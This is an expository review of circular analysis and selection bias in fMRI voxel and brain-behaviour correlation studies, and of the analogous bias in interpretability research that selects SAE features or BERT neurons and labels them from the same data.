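The false difference arises because A appears in both contrasts. Noise can raise a voxel's A − D by raising A or by lowering D. With equal amounts of data in each condition, the two contribute equally on average, so noise that adds one unit to a voxel's A − D will add half a unit to its A − B. Any contrast that includes A or D could be biased in the same way. B − C would be safe in this design because it shares neither condition with the contrast used to select the voxels.

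Kriegeskorte and colleagues object to such bar charts even when researchers defend them as mere description, because the selection distorts the heights of the bars. They liken the charts to a blend of real data and a drawing of the hypothesis. Since the distortion usually favours the hypothesis, they call circularity "the error that beautifies results" and suspect that journals have unintentionally rewarded it.

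### Unequal amounts of data

A common way to avoid the problem is to select voxels by a contrast that seems unrelated to the one of interest. A researcher who wants to test A − B might select the voxels with the largest A + B, those that respond most strongly to the two conditions combined. The contrasts have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0.

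With equal amounts of data this works. Luck in A and luck in B raise A + B equally, and their effects on A − B cancel. But suppose there are 150 images of A and only 50 of B. The average for B is then noisier, and voxels with an unusually high A + B mostly owe it to luck in B. Their A − B comes out too low. If σ² is the variance of the noise in one image, and the noise is independent from image to image, the covariance of the two contrasts is

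cov(A + B, A − B) = var(A) − var(B) = σ²/150 − σ²/50

which is negative. For each unit that noise adds to A + B, it takes on average half a unit off A − B.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues give a general criterion for ordinary regression:

c_selᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ c_test = 0

c_sel and c_test are the weights for selection and the test, and X is the design matrix. In the simplest case, X has a row for each image and a column for each condition, with a 1 where the image belongs to the condition and a 0 elsewhere. The term (XᵀX)⁻¹ then divides each product of weights by the number of images in that condition. In the example, the left side is 1/150 − 1/50, or about −0.013, so the selection is biased.

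This can easily happen in an experiment on how the brain responds to faces, places and objects, even when the selection seems harmless. Suppose researchers select every voxel that responds to pictures in general, with weights (1, 1, 1), and then compare faces with the average of the other two, with weights (1, −½, −½). If they showed 100 images of faces but only 50 each of places and objects, the criterion gives 1/100 − ½/50 − ½/50 = −0.01, and the comparison will understate the response to faces. Unequal numbers are hard to avoid when trials are sorted by participants' behaviour, such as whether they answered correctly.

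Noise that persists over time can cause bias even in a balanced design. If a matrix S describes how independent noise mixes across images, the criterion becomes

c_selᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ S Sᵀ X (XᵀX)⁻¹ c_test = 0

To check both formulas, Kriegeskorte and colleagues generated 200,000 random time courses of 200 images each and kept the 1% with the highest A + B. In those, A − B was unbiased only when both the design was balanced and the noise was independent. They expect the bias from persistent noise to be small in many fMRI cases. That bias does not arise in analyses that compare one number per person.

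The bias from unequal conditions can be removed by weighting each condition by its share of the data when computing the average. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) show this in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* for recordings of electrical and magnetic brain activity, where researchers often find the moment and sensor with the strongest average response and then compare conditions there. With 150 and 50 images, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the criterion gives 0.75/150 − 0.25/50 = 0. These weights are not orthogonal to (1, −1), so orthogonal weights are neither sufficient nor necessary. In simulations with 100 trials divided between two conditions, from 10 and 90 to 50 and 50, the plain average biased the comparison towards the smaller condition whenever the numbers were unequal, while the weighted average showed no bias at any division.

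Some researchers select voxels with an omnibus F test, which measures how well all the conditions together explain the signal. When the data are pure noise and a single condition is compared against rest, this test selects large positive and large negative effects equally often, so the errors average out to zero. However, it discards the voxels with effects near zero, which would have given most of the non-significant results. The remaining voxels therefore also produce too many false positives, in both directions.

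### Weighting and sorting

Defining a region amounts to giving each voxel a weight of 1 if it is inside and 0 if it is outside. A linear classifier does the same thing with weights of any size. It calculates

score = w₁ × signal₁ + w₂ × signal₂ + …

and assigns the pattern to A or B according to whether the score is above a threshold. Choosing the weights from the data is therefore a more flexible kind of selection, and it has more room for overfitting, which means adapting to the noise.

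With enough voxels, a classifier can overfit completely, separating its training patterns perfectly whether or not the conditions really differ. Suppose a region has 100 voxels and the experiment provides 50 patterns for each of two conditions. Each pattern is a point in a space of 100 dimensions, and the classifier tries to separate the two conditions with a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Two points on a line can always be separated by a cut between them. Three points in two dimensions can be separated by a straight line, however they are divided between the conditions, unless they lie in a row. Four points in three dimensions can be separated by a plane, unless they all lie in one plane. Each added dimension allows one more point, so 99 dimensions are enough to separate the 100 patterns.

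Counting equations gives the same result. Requiring a score of +1 for every A and −1 for every B gives 100 equations in 101 unknowns, which are the 100 weights and the threshold. For random points, a solution almost always exists, whatever their labels. A classifier trained on random data will therefore label all of its training data correctly but do no better than chance on new data. The same applies to a probe in a language model. The activations of GPT-2 Small consist of 768 numbers at each position, enough for a probe without regularisation to separate several hundred sentences labelled by coin toss.

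Researchers know not to test a classifier on its own training data, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues had not come across a paper in their field that did. Yet the decoding analysis, which used weights of only 0 and 1, also reached more than 90% accuracy on noise. The distortion was much smaller in the simulated region because its voxels had to form one connected cluster, which leaves less freedom to fit noise than picking scattered voxels does. Smoothing the images has a similar effect. High-resolution scans increase the distortion because they offer more voxels to choose from, and those voxels are noisier.

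Sorting voxels by their responses selects several groups at once. Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave 500 simulated neurons or voxels random responses to four conditions, grouped them by the condition that drew the largest response, and averaged each group. Every group appeared strongly and significantly tuned to its own condition. The apparent tuning is this strong because the largest of four random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, while the other three average about 0.34 below it.

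Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a subtler case, in which a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons and the researchers then divide the neurons by how active they were before treatment. The groups seem to respond differently because neurons that were very quiet or very active partly by chance tend to be closer to average at the next measurement, regardless of the treatment.

### How common the error was

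Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%). Another 20 (14%) did not describe their methods well enough to judge.

They counted a paper toward the 42% if it contained even one circular analysis, including when its main claim rested on something else. They also could not measure how large the distortions were, so they did not conclude that 42% of the papers were wrong. Their impression, which they did not quantify, was that the most extreme forms were rare and that the most common form was the mildest, in which a region's average is plotted or tested on the same scans that were used to define the region.

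In the answers that Yarkoni quotes, Nichols calls false positives from circularity "minimal" and biased effect sizes common. He considers the failure to correct for multiple tests the more serious source of false positives. His view that circularity produces few false positives is plausible for the mildest form, where a corrected map has already established the effect and the analysis of the region only exaggerates its size. It does not hold when researchers use the region to test a different but related question, as the 20 false differences between A and B show, or when they decode from voxels that they chose with the test data. Yarkoni agrees with Nichols but adds that the bias in effect sizes is probably very large in most cases. Exaggerated effect sizes were also central to the dispute over correlations between brain activity and personality, which began the same year.

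Button (2019), in *Double dipping revisited*, recalls that the survey "shook the fMRI community to its core", partly because the papers it covered came from prestigious journals. Ten years after the survey, she judged that the error was "not yet" a thing of the past. One obstacle was the cost of scanning enough people. The average fMRI study in 2015 still had only 19 participants, too few to split into one group for choosing a region and another for testing it.

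Some circular analyses are also hard to recognise because they appear to use separate data. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a review of 86 imaging studies of how the brain reorganises language after a stroke, cites eight papers that defined a region using one group of people and then compared that group with another. Chance variation in only the first group's data helped to choose the voxels, so that group will tend to seem more active in the region even if the two groups are identical.

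Other researchers knowingly select and test sites on the same data. *Translation direction and word familiarity in word translation* describes an experiment that measured blood oxygen in Japanese learners of English by shining light through the scalp. The researchers tested for differences between tasks only at the measurement sites that had shown significant activation in the same data. They acknowledge the risk of double dipping, but explain that they could not specify the sites in advance or recruit many more people. They publish the results for every site so that others can reuse them.

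## Inflated brain-behaviour correlations and the dispute over them

Circular analysis can also distort comparisons between people. Suppose researchers scan volunteers, measure a trait such as anxiety with a questionnaire, and look for voxels that respond more strongly in anxious people. They usually summarise the result as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. By the late 2000s, major journals were publishing very high correlations. One study scanned 13 people during a game designed to make them feel rejected, and found that distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. In another, proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with the response of the right cuneus to angry speech. If that figure were accurate, the response would account for 92% of the variation in proneness to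 anxiety.

Vul and colleagues thought such numbers were too high to be credible. Their paper circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience" before a journal published it in 2009 under a milder title, with several replies and a rejoinder.

### A ceiling set by measurement error

Random error in a measurement weakens its correlation with anything else. Suppose a questionnaire score A is the sum of a person's true trait a and random error, and the measured brain response B is the sum of a true response b and separate error. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that is not error. Researchers can estimate it by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results.

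The errors do not change the covariance of A and B, because they are unrelated to each other and to a and b. They do enlarge the standard deviations, since sd(a) = sd(A) × √reliability(A), and likewise for b. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

r(A, B) = cov(a, b) / (sd(A) × sd(B)) = r(a, b) × √(reliability(A) × reliability(B))

Vul and colleagues concluded from earlier research that personality and emotion questionnaires seldom have a reliability above 0.8. The reliability of brain measures varied more, with retest correlations that ranged from 0 to 0.76 across regions in a finger-tapping study and averaged 0.60 in a memory study. If the brain measure has a reliability of 0.7, the highest correlation to expect between it and a questionnaire is √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (the paper gives 0.74). Even that assumes a perfect true correlation, as if a single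 region, measured with a single contrast, fully determined the trait.

The formula describes whole populations, so a small sample can exceed the ceiling by chance. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.’s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, put the margin of error at about ±0.4 for 25 people, which would make an observed correlation of 0.9 compatible with a true correlation of 0.7. Their approximation is poor for high correlations, as they partly acknowledge. For a true correlation of 0.7, a more exact calculation puts 95% of samples of 25 people between 0.42 and 0.86, but with 12 people the range extends up to 0.91.

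In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) conceded that the only absolute limit on a sample correlation is 1. The value of 0.74 is the average to expect under an implausibly favourable assumption, so a few higher correlations would not be surprising, but they had found 78.

### Where the high correlations came from

Vul and colleagues searched for fMRI studies of topics such as jealousy, altruism and grief, and found 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between brain activity and a trait. The published methods were often too brief to show how the researchers had chosen their voxels, so Vul and colleagues emailed them to ask, and received replies about 53 of the articles. In 28 of the 53, the researchers had correlated the trait with every voxel separately, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported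 the correlation in those voxels from the same data. These circular analyses produced 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74.

A simulation showed how high a correlation this procedure could produce when no real one existed. Each of 1,000 simulated experiments had 10 participants, 10,000 voxels and one trait, with independent random numbers for the voxel activity and trait values. The analysis kept the voxels that correlated positively with the trait at p < 0.01, averaged their activity and correlated the average with the trait. The result was a very high correlation and a convincing scatter plot.

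The threshold guarantees this. A test of a correlation r in n people converts it to a t statistic, and turning the conversion around gives the smallest correlation that can pass:

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

With 10 people and a one-sided threshold of p < 0.01, a voxel's correlation with the trait must reach 0.72 (t = 2.90) to pass. About 100 of the 10,000 voxels pass by chance, with an average correlation of 0.78. Averaging their activity raises the correlation above 0.99, because the voxels all correlate with the trait while the rest of their noise cancels out. Neighbouring voxels in a real brain share much of their noise, so averaging has less effect there, but the minimum of 0.72 still applies.

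Researchers often published scatter plots to show that a correlation did not depend on one or two unusual people. In a circular analysis, such plots give little reassurance because the threshold tends to select voxels whose noise happens to correlate with the trait.

The same bias can create an apparent difference between groups. In a study of jealousy, activity in the insula correlated at 0.88 with men's jealousy but at −0.03 with women's. In part of the temporal lobe, the correlation was 0.88 for women and −0.07 for men. The contrast between the sexes was highly significant, but the researchers had picked the insula voxel for its correlation with jealousy in men and the temporal voxel for its correlation in women. Only the two correlations near zero were unaffected by this selection, and random data could have produced the same pattern.

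Psychologists knew about this error long before brain scanners existed. In 1950, Cureton selected the test items that best predicted purely random outcomes, then measured the accuracy of those items on the same data. The items appeared highly valid. His one-word interpretation of all such results was "Baloney", which Vul and colleagues quote.

### Whether the correlation was ever meant as an estimate

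Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, objected that the paper had misdescribed how researchers draw conclusions. In their account, a whole-brain regression is a single valid test that looks for voxels with a nonzero correlation and corrects for the number of voxels. The correlation reported afterwards describes the voxels found and is not a second test. For a given sample size, it carries the same information as the uncorrected p-value, as the formula above implies.

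In *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, the statisticians Lindquist and Gelman found this a compelling account of what most of the studies had done. (Lindquist disclosed that he worked with Wager.) They added that readers might still take the reported correlation at face value, although selection has "radically inflated" it.

The rejoinder gives examples of researchers doing this. A 2005 paper that Lieberman co-wrote compared two predictors of how accurately people sense their own bodies. A circularly selected brain response accounted for 74% of the variation, while a neuroticism questionnaire, which involved no such selection, accounted for 16%. The paper concluded that the brain response was a substantially better predictor and that such methods might explain far more of human behaviour than questionnaires could. That comparison makes sense only if both percentages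 estimate how strong the relationships are. Another researcher, in a university press release, called his circular correlations "insanely strong". These passages make it hard to maintain that everyone understood the numbers as mere descriptions.

Nichols and Poline agreed that the correlations were not comparable with ordinary ones, but put more of the responsibility on readers. They pointed out that geneticists publish plots of uncorrected p-values from hundreds of thousands of tests without misleading their colleagues. The analogy is imperfect, because people routinely read a correlation as the strength of an effect but rarely read a p-value from such a plot that way. Nichols and Poline wanted researchers to report a corrected p-value to show that an effect exists and a slope, such as questionnaire points per percent of signal change, to show its size. A slope is easier to interpret than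 a correlation, but it is also inflated if it was chosen for its significance.

### Whether the effects were real

Many readers took the noise simulation to mean that the published effects did not exist. Nichols and Poline called the simulation irrelevant to studies that had corrected properly for multiple comparisons, because with a family-wise error rate of 5%, the voxels on the map are very probably real. Vul and colleagues accepted this and said that their use of pure noise might have encouraged a misreading. They did not object to using a corrected map as evidence that a correlation is not zero.

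Some corrections were faulty, however. The study of social rejection used the lenient rule that Lieberman and Cunningham later recommended, and reported a false-positive chance of less than one in a million per voxel. When Vul and colleagues simulated the study's scans, they found that this rate required a minimum cluster size of 41 voxels, not ten. The error apparently came from using figures calculated for single flat slices with much less smoothing. Vul and colleagues found this error in several papers, but not in most of the literature.

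They also doubted the value of knowing only that a correlation differs from zero. Anxious people may breathe faster or drink more coffee, and either habit changes the blood-oxygen signal. A true correlation of 0.1 could easily come from such a side effect, while one of 0.96 would be a major finding. Lindquist and Gelman went further, arguing that hardly any two groups have exactly the same average blood flow, so with enough participants, significant correlations would appear over most of the brain even after correction. Rejecting the null hypothesis of exactly zero would then be uninformative.

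### How large the inflation was

Every side accepted that selection had inflated the correlations, but their estimates of the inflation differed widely. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager called the bias modest because the circular correlations in the survey were on average about 0.12 higher than the independent ones. This comparison understates the bias if the independent correlations are also too high, which is likely because journals prefer significant results. Lieberman and colleagues argued instead that the independent correlations were too low, because some researchers had chosen voxels for their strong average response to a task. Such voxels tend to differ little between people, which leaves less variation to correlate with anything. But this does not apply to regions defined purely by anatomy, which the survey also included, and Vul and colleagues found no difference between the correlations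 from the two kinds of region.

The argument over noise depended on sample size. Lieberman and colleagues simulated studies of typical size and found that noise alone rarely produced large correlations. The average study in the survey had 18 participants, compared with 10 in the original simulation. Vul and colleagues replied that the studies reporting correlations of 0.8 had an average of 12 participants and never more than 16. Among 10,000 independent voxels of pure noise, about 27 would be expected to show a correlation of 0.8 or more with 10 participants, 9 with 12 participants and 0.3 with 18. So noise could have produced the most extreme results in the smallest studies, though this does not show that it did.

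The most direct way to measure inflation is to analyse the same data with and without independent selection. Poldrack and Mumford (2009), in *Independence in ROI analysis*, did this with a published dataset. They found that correlations above 0.8 can occur even in a region chosen with independent data, and concluded that Vul and colleagues were wrong to call such correlations implausible. But one correlation in their reanalysis fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56 when they kept selection and measurement separate. Vul and colleagues, who knew of no other such reanalysis, describe this as an overestimate by a factor of two, which is true of the variation explained (66% against 31%) but not of the correlation. A single case cannot give a correction factor for other studies, because inflation depends on the true effect and the noise, which vary between studies.

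Vul and colleagues wrote that the circular correlations meant "almost nothing". NIH teaching slides on the AFNI software state that selection does bias correlations upwards, but reject this conclusion: "Unquantified bias doesn't imply no meaning". A very high circular correlation is some evidence that a real one exists, particularly in a larger sample with a sound correction, but it gives very little idea of whether the real one is 0.6 or 0.2.

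Lieberman and colleagues also pointed to findings that other studies had replicated. Replication can support the claim that a region is involved in a trait, provided that researchers decide beforehand how close the second location must be to the first to count as a replication. To confirm the strength of a correlation, a study has to measure it in new people, in a region chosen without their data. As far as Vul and colleagues knew, nobody had done this for any of the circular correlations in the survey.

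### Small samples inflate results without circularity

Tal Yarkoni agreed that the correlations were badly inflated but thought circularity was not the main reason. In *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), he imagines a researcher who does everything Vul and colleagues ask. The researcher defines ten regions by anatomy, averages the voxels in each, and tests each average against a trait in 20 people. The significance threshold is 0.005, which is 0.05 corrected for ten tests. In this example, the true correlation is 0.4 in every region.

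A result is then significant only if the observed correlation is at least 0.6. Each test has a 13% chance of detecting the effect (its power), so on average 1.3 of the ten regions pass. The true correlation is 0.4, so the observed correlation in any region that passes is at least 0.2 too high. In 10,000 simulated tests, the significant correlations averaged 0.69.

The minimum falls as the sample grows. The same threshold gives:

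| Participants | Smallest significant correlation | Approximate power for a true 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.60 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.39 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 91% |

With 100 people, almost every sample reaches significance, so the significant results are nearly representative of all results. With 20, only samples whose correlations are unusually high by chance do, so the published correlation depends more on the threshold than on the true correlation. At a threshold of p < 0.001, the average significant correlation from 20 people hardly changes with the true one, and even a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.73 on average.

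Low power also makes effects look more localised than they are. If neuroticism correlated at 0.3 with activity in half the brain, a study of 20 people would probably detect one or two small regions, each with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.80. The researchers would conclude that neuroticism depends strongly on a few regions, when the relationship is weak and widespread.

Yarkoni knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more people that had reported a correlation of 0.8. One research group had twice tested the relationship between a personality trait and activity in the anterior cingulate during a memory task. It found correlations from −0.63 to −0.84 across conditions in the first study, of 14 people, and −0.28 in the second, of 53. In the survey by Vul and colleagues, smaller studies also reported stronger correlations, among both the circular and the independent studies.

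Yarkoni's explanation is closer to the original one than his emphasis suggests. In both, researchers report only the correlations that pass a threshold. A circular analysis applies the threshold to tens of thousands of voxels within one study, while Yarkoni's careful researcher applies it to ten regions when deciding what to report. The rejoinder compares circular analysis to a very large file drawer, the traditional term for non-significant results that researchers leave unreported. Independent data give an unbiased correlation for a region only if the researcher reports it whatever the outcome. Vul and colleagues' remedy is therefore not enough on its own, and neither is a moderately larger sample if the researcher still reports the best of 100,000 voxels.

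Lindquist and Gelman proposed to correct the estimates themselves by fitting all the voxels in one model. It estimates how widely the true correlations vary and then pulls each observed correlation towards the average, more strongly when the data are noisier. In a simple version,

adjusted r = average + (observed r − average) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true correlations and E is the variance of the error in each observed one. If true correlations are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 18 participants measure each with a standard error of 0.24, an observed 0.8 shrinks to about 0.33. The difficulty is to model how voxels and their errors depend on one another, which the two statisticians thought was presumably why researchers seldom used the method.

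### Correlations in tens of thousands of people

In 2009, nobody knew how large the true correlations were. Yarkoni could argue only that values above 0.5 were unlikely, since psychologists seldom find correlations above 0.4 between two different measures. Much larger datasets later made it possible to measure the true correlations. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, combined three datasets totalling about 50,000 people, while the median neuroimaging study had about 25. The main dataset was the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, which covers 11,874 American children aged nine and ten. The other two were the Human Connectome Project, with 1,200 young adults, and the UK Biobank, with 35,735 older adults.

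Marek and colleagues based most of their analysis on two kinds of brain measure, cortical thickness and resting-state connectivity, which is how closely the signals in two regions rise and fall together. In 3,928 children who had kept still enough in the scanner, they correlated these measures with 41 others, mostly of cognition and mental health. The median size of the resulting correlations, about 11 million in all, was 0.01, ignoring the sign. The top 1% were above 0.06, and the largest that reappeared in a separate half of the sample was 0.16, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variation.

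Unreliable measurement explains only part of this. In these children, reliability was 0.90 for the cognitive tests and 0.48 for connectivity, which limits the observable correlation to 0.66 by the formula of Vul and colleagues. Dividing the strongest correlation, 0.16, by 0.66 gives 0.24, so it would still be modest with perfect measurement.

Small studies have no realistic chance of measuring such effects. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach 0.40 in either direction to be significant at 0.05. A true correlation of 0.06 can therefore reach significance only if chance inflates it more than sixfold or produces a large correlation with the wrong sign, which would account for about a fifth of the significant results. When samples of 25 people were drawn repeatedly from the same population, the 99% margin of error was ±0.52, and two samples could support opposite conclusions.

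Correlations were still inflated in samples that most neuroscientists would consider large. With 1,000 people, at least half of the significant correlations were at least double their true size, and the tests missed between 75% and 100% of the associations. With 1,964 people, the top 1% of correlations were too high by an average of 0.07, or 78%. A quarter of attempted replications succeeded at that sample size with a significance threshold of 0.05, compared with about 5% in samples below 500.

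Correcting for multiple tests made replication less likely, for the same reason as in Yarkoni's example. A stricter threshold admits only the correlations that chance has exaggerated most, and these shrink in the next sample. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% power takes about 2,200 people without correction and 9,500 with a Bonferroni correction. The correction still keeps out false positives, but it cannot make up for a sample that is too small.

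These figures do not apply directly to every study that Vul and colleagues criticised. Many of those studies measured the brain's response to a specific task, sometimes alongside the feeling that the task provoked, whereas Marek and colleagues looked mainly at resting brains and general traits. They did compare 86 task contrasts with 39 behavioural measures in the Human Connectome Project, and the correlations were about as small as those for connectivity. A task closely matched to a trait may still do better, but a true correlation near 0.8 would be far larger than any in these datasets.

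The results are also little evidence against small studies of other kinds. Marek and colleagues point out that 25 people can be enough to map how brains respond on average, and that repeated scans of one person can map that person's brain precisely. The effects of brain injuries or treatments are often much larger than ordinary differences between people.

### Predicting traits from many regions

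Much of the later debate concerned multivariate methods, which combine many brain measures into one prediction instead of testing them one at a time. In the same dataset, these methods performed better than single measures. The best prediction of crystallised intelligence (knowledge such as vocabulary) correlated at 0.39 with the actual scores in new people, compared with 0.16 for the best single connection. But multivariate models could also fit noise more easily. Marek and colleagues' models averaged a correlation of 0.46 in the data used to build them and 0.17 in new data, a fall of 63%.

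Wager, who had defended social neuroscience in 2009, returned to the subject in a paper on brain-wide association studies (BWAS). *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Spisak, Bingel and Wager, 2023) acknowledges that studies testing one voxel at a time lack power and reliability, but argues that multivariate models address many of these problems. Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) published a reply alongside it. The two positions are compatible for some traits, because the required sample depends on the strength of the effect. If the true correlation between predicted and measured trait is 0.39, detecting it with 80% power at a threshold of 0.05 takes about 50 people, while a correlation of 0.1 takes nearly 800. These figures are only for testing a finished model. Building the model takes further data, and a moderate sample may not be enough to learn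 which connections matter.

The way Marek and colleagues estimated power has a weakness related to circular analysis. They drew random subsamples from the full dataset and checked how often each agreed with the full dataset's result. Because the subsamples and the full dataset share participants, they also share chance patterns. If a correlation is truly zero but came out significant in the full dataset by chance, random redraws of the same size as the full dataset will also find it significant more than half the time. *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* (Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet, 2025) examines this kind of bias. It tends to make large samples look more dependable than they are, so correcting it would not show that small studies are reliable. The comparisons between two separate halves of the dataset are less vulnerable.

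Researchers can also gain power without a larger sample by changing the study's design, the subject of *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024). The choice of participants matters because a correlation depends on how much people differ. If the relationship is linear and researchers recruit people with twice the usual spread in a trait, a correlation of 0.06 rises to about 0.12, and the number of people needed for 80% power falls from about 2,200 to 550. However, the correlation of 0.12 does not describe the general population. Which patients a study includes can matter too, as the title of *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* indicates.

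The same paper cites an estimate that the median fMRI study published in 2023 had around 30 participants. That may be enough for the many such studies that map average responses. In a study of differences between people, a correlation across 30 participants would have to reach 0.36 to be significant at 0.05, which is more than twice the largest correlation that Marek and colleagues could replicate for any single brain measure.

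## Picking the best neuron or feature and describing it with the same examples

Interpretability researchers often run the kind of search that produced the inflated brain-behaviour correlations, with features in place of voxels and prompts in place of people. Scoring the winning feature on the same prompts that picked it inflates its score. The amount of inflation depends mostly on the number of prompts, and prompts cost far less than brain scans.

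### The best of 16,384 features

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, none of which has anything to do with the colour blue. A researcher collects 100 prompts, half of them about blue things, and correlates each feature's activation with the blue or not-blue label. Every true correlation is zero, but with 100 prompts each measured one has a standard error of about 1/√100, or 0.1. If the features are independent and their correlations roughly normal, the chance that any one of them falls more than four standard errors from zero, in either direction, is about 0.000063. Then

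16,384 × 0.000063 ≈ 1

so the researcher should expect about one feature with a correlation beyond ±0.4. A fuller calculation puts the average size of the largest correlation at 0.40, with 95% of such searches ending between 0.36 and 0.46.

Taken alone, a correlation of 0.40 in 100 prompts has a p-value of about 0.00004, and the feature would sort about 67% of the prompts correctly. On new prompts, its expected correlation is zero and it would sort half of them correctly. A Bonferroni correction would usually catch the error, since with 16,384 tests a correlation has to reach 0.45 to be significant.

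Using more prompts quickly reduces the problem. The last column below shows the case where the dictionary also contains one real feature for blue, with a true correlation of 0.3.

| Prompts | Largest correlation among the unrelated features | Chance that the real feature ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.68 | under 1% |
| 100 | 0.40 | about 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | over 99% |

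With 100 prompts, the search would usually miss the real feature and return a useless one with a higher score. If 10,000 prompts were used both to choose a feature and to measure its correlation of 0.6, the analysis would still be circular, but selection can have added no more than a few hundredths to the correlation. The size of the dictionary matters much less than the number of prompts. With a million unrelated features and 100 prompts, the largest correlation would be about 0.48.

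Real SAE features are neither roughly normal nor independent. Most are zero on most prompts, and a feature that is active on only k of the 100 prompts cannot have a correlation above √(k/(100 − k)) with the labels. For five prompts the limit is 0.23, so sparsity makes the largest correlation smaller. But sparsity also makes it easier to mistake an unrelated feature for one that detects blue things. If an unrelated feature is active on five prompts, there is a 2.8% chance that all five are about blue things. Among 16,384 such features, a researcher looking for ones that are active only on blue prompts would find about 460.

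For sparse features, the number of activations is a better guide to the sample size than the number of prompts. In the GPT-2 dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues used, 64 of 16,384 features are active at each position. If the researcher reads one position per prompt, the average feature is active about 0.4 times in 100 prompts and 39 times in 10,000. Thirty-nine activations would be convincing if all were on blue prompts, but many features are much rarer than average and would need far more text.

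Correlation between features lowers the effective number of tests, as it does for voxels. If the 16,384 features formed 1,000 groups of near-duplicates, the largest correlation would average 0.34, and about 15 near-duplicates of the selected feature would seem to confirm the result. Correlation between prompts lowers the effective sample size, which can raise the largest chance correlation by much more. Researchers often write a few templates and fill in different words. If 100 prompts came from ten templates, and the features responded only to the template, the effective sample size would be ten and the best unrelated feature would correlate at about 0.94.

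### Searching a dictionary for a concept

Such searches are older than SAEs. Barez and colleagues describe how early researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks or brackets. They also describe how Dalvi and colleagues automated the search in 2019 using the weights of a trained probe. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) cites a 2020 study by Mu and Andreas that observed every neuron and picked out the meaningful ones by their responses. These methods lead to error only when someone measures the result on the same data used to select the neurons.

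A sound version of the search appears in Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, who tested whether SAE features make better probes than raw activations. They worked mainly with Google's model Gemma-2-9B and SAEs of up to a million features. For each concept they scored every feature on the training prompts:

score = | mean activation on prompts with the concept − mean activation on the others |

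They kept the 16 or 128 features with the highest scores, trained a logistic regression probe on them, and measured its AUC on separate test prompts, so selecting the features could not inflate the result. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random prompt with the concept higher than a random prompt without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A feature can score well on separate test prompts without representing the concept. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a test AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French. They then had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The test prompts were new, but they were in English like the training prompts, so they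 could not reveal that the feature was tied to one language.

Some features matched a concept for an irrelevant reason. One that was active on strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation, could identify headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78. Another separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human texts.

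Choosing the headline feature as the best of 128 candidates cannot explain these figures. If all 128 had been useless, the best AUC would have been about 0.65 on 100 balanced test prompts and about 0.53 on 1,945, the average test set size. The features did separate the two classes, so the problem is again the weak null hypothesis, and held-out data cannot fix that either.

Researchers can also choose neurons without labelled examples of the concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons based on the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and a readout of what they add to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap then tested the neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained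 on labelled examples. Because the selection used no labels, chance patterns in the labels could not have inflated the results.

### Labels from the strongest examples

To find out what a given feature stands for, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and label it with what those passages have in common. Here they select examples instead of features, so the label can mislead even if the feature was picked at random.

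Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this out when they tried to confirm their labels on a second dataset. BERT is an early transformer that represents text as lists of numbers. Its last layer summarises a sentence with 768 numbers, and they called each one a neuron. They took 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

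The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from the novels described characters pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Any one of these three sets alone would have supported a confident label.

To see how common this was, the researchers drew neurons at random and collected the top ten sentences for each from a given dataset. They did the same for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers, and added sets of ten sentences chosen at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the set was a top ten or a random ten.

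| Ten sentences from | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
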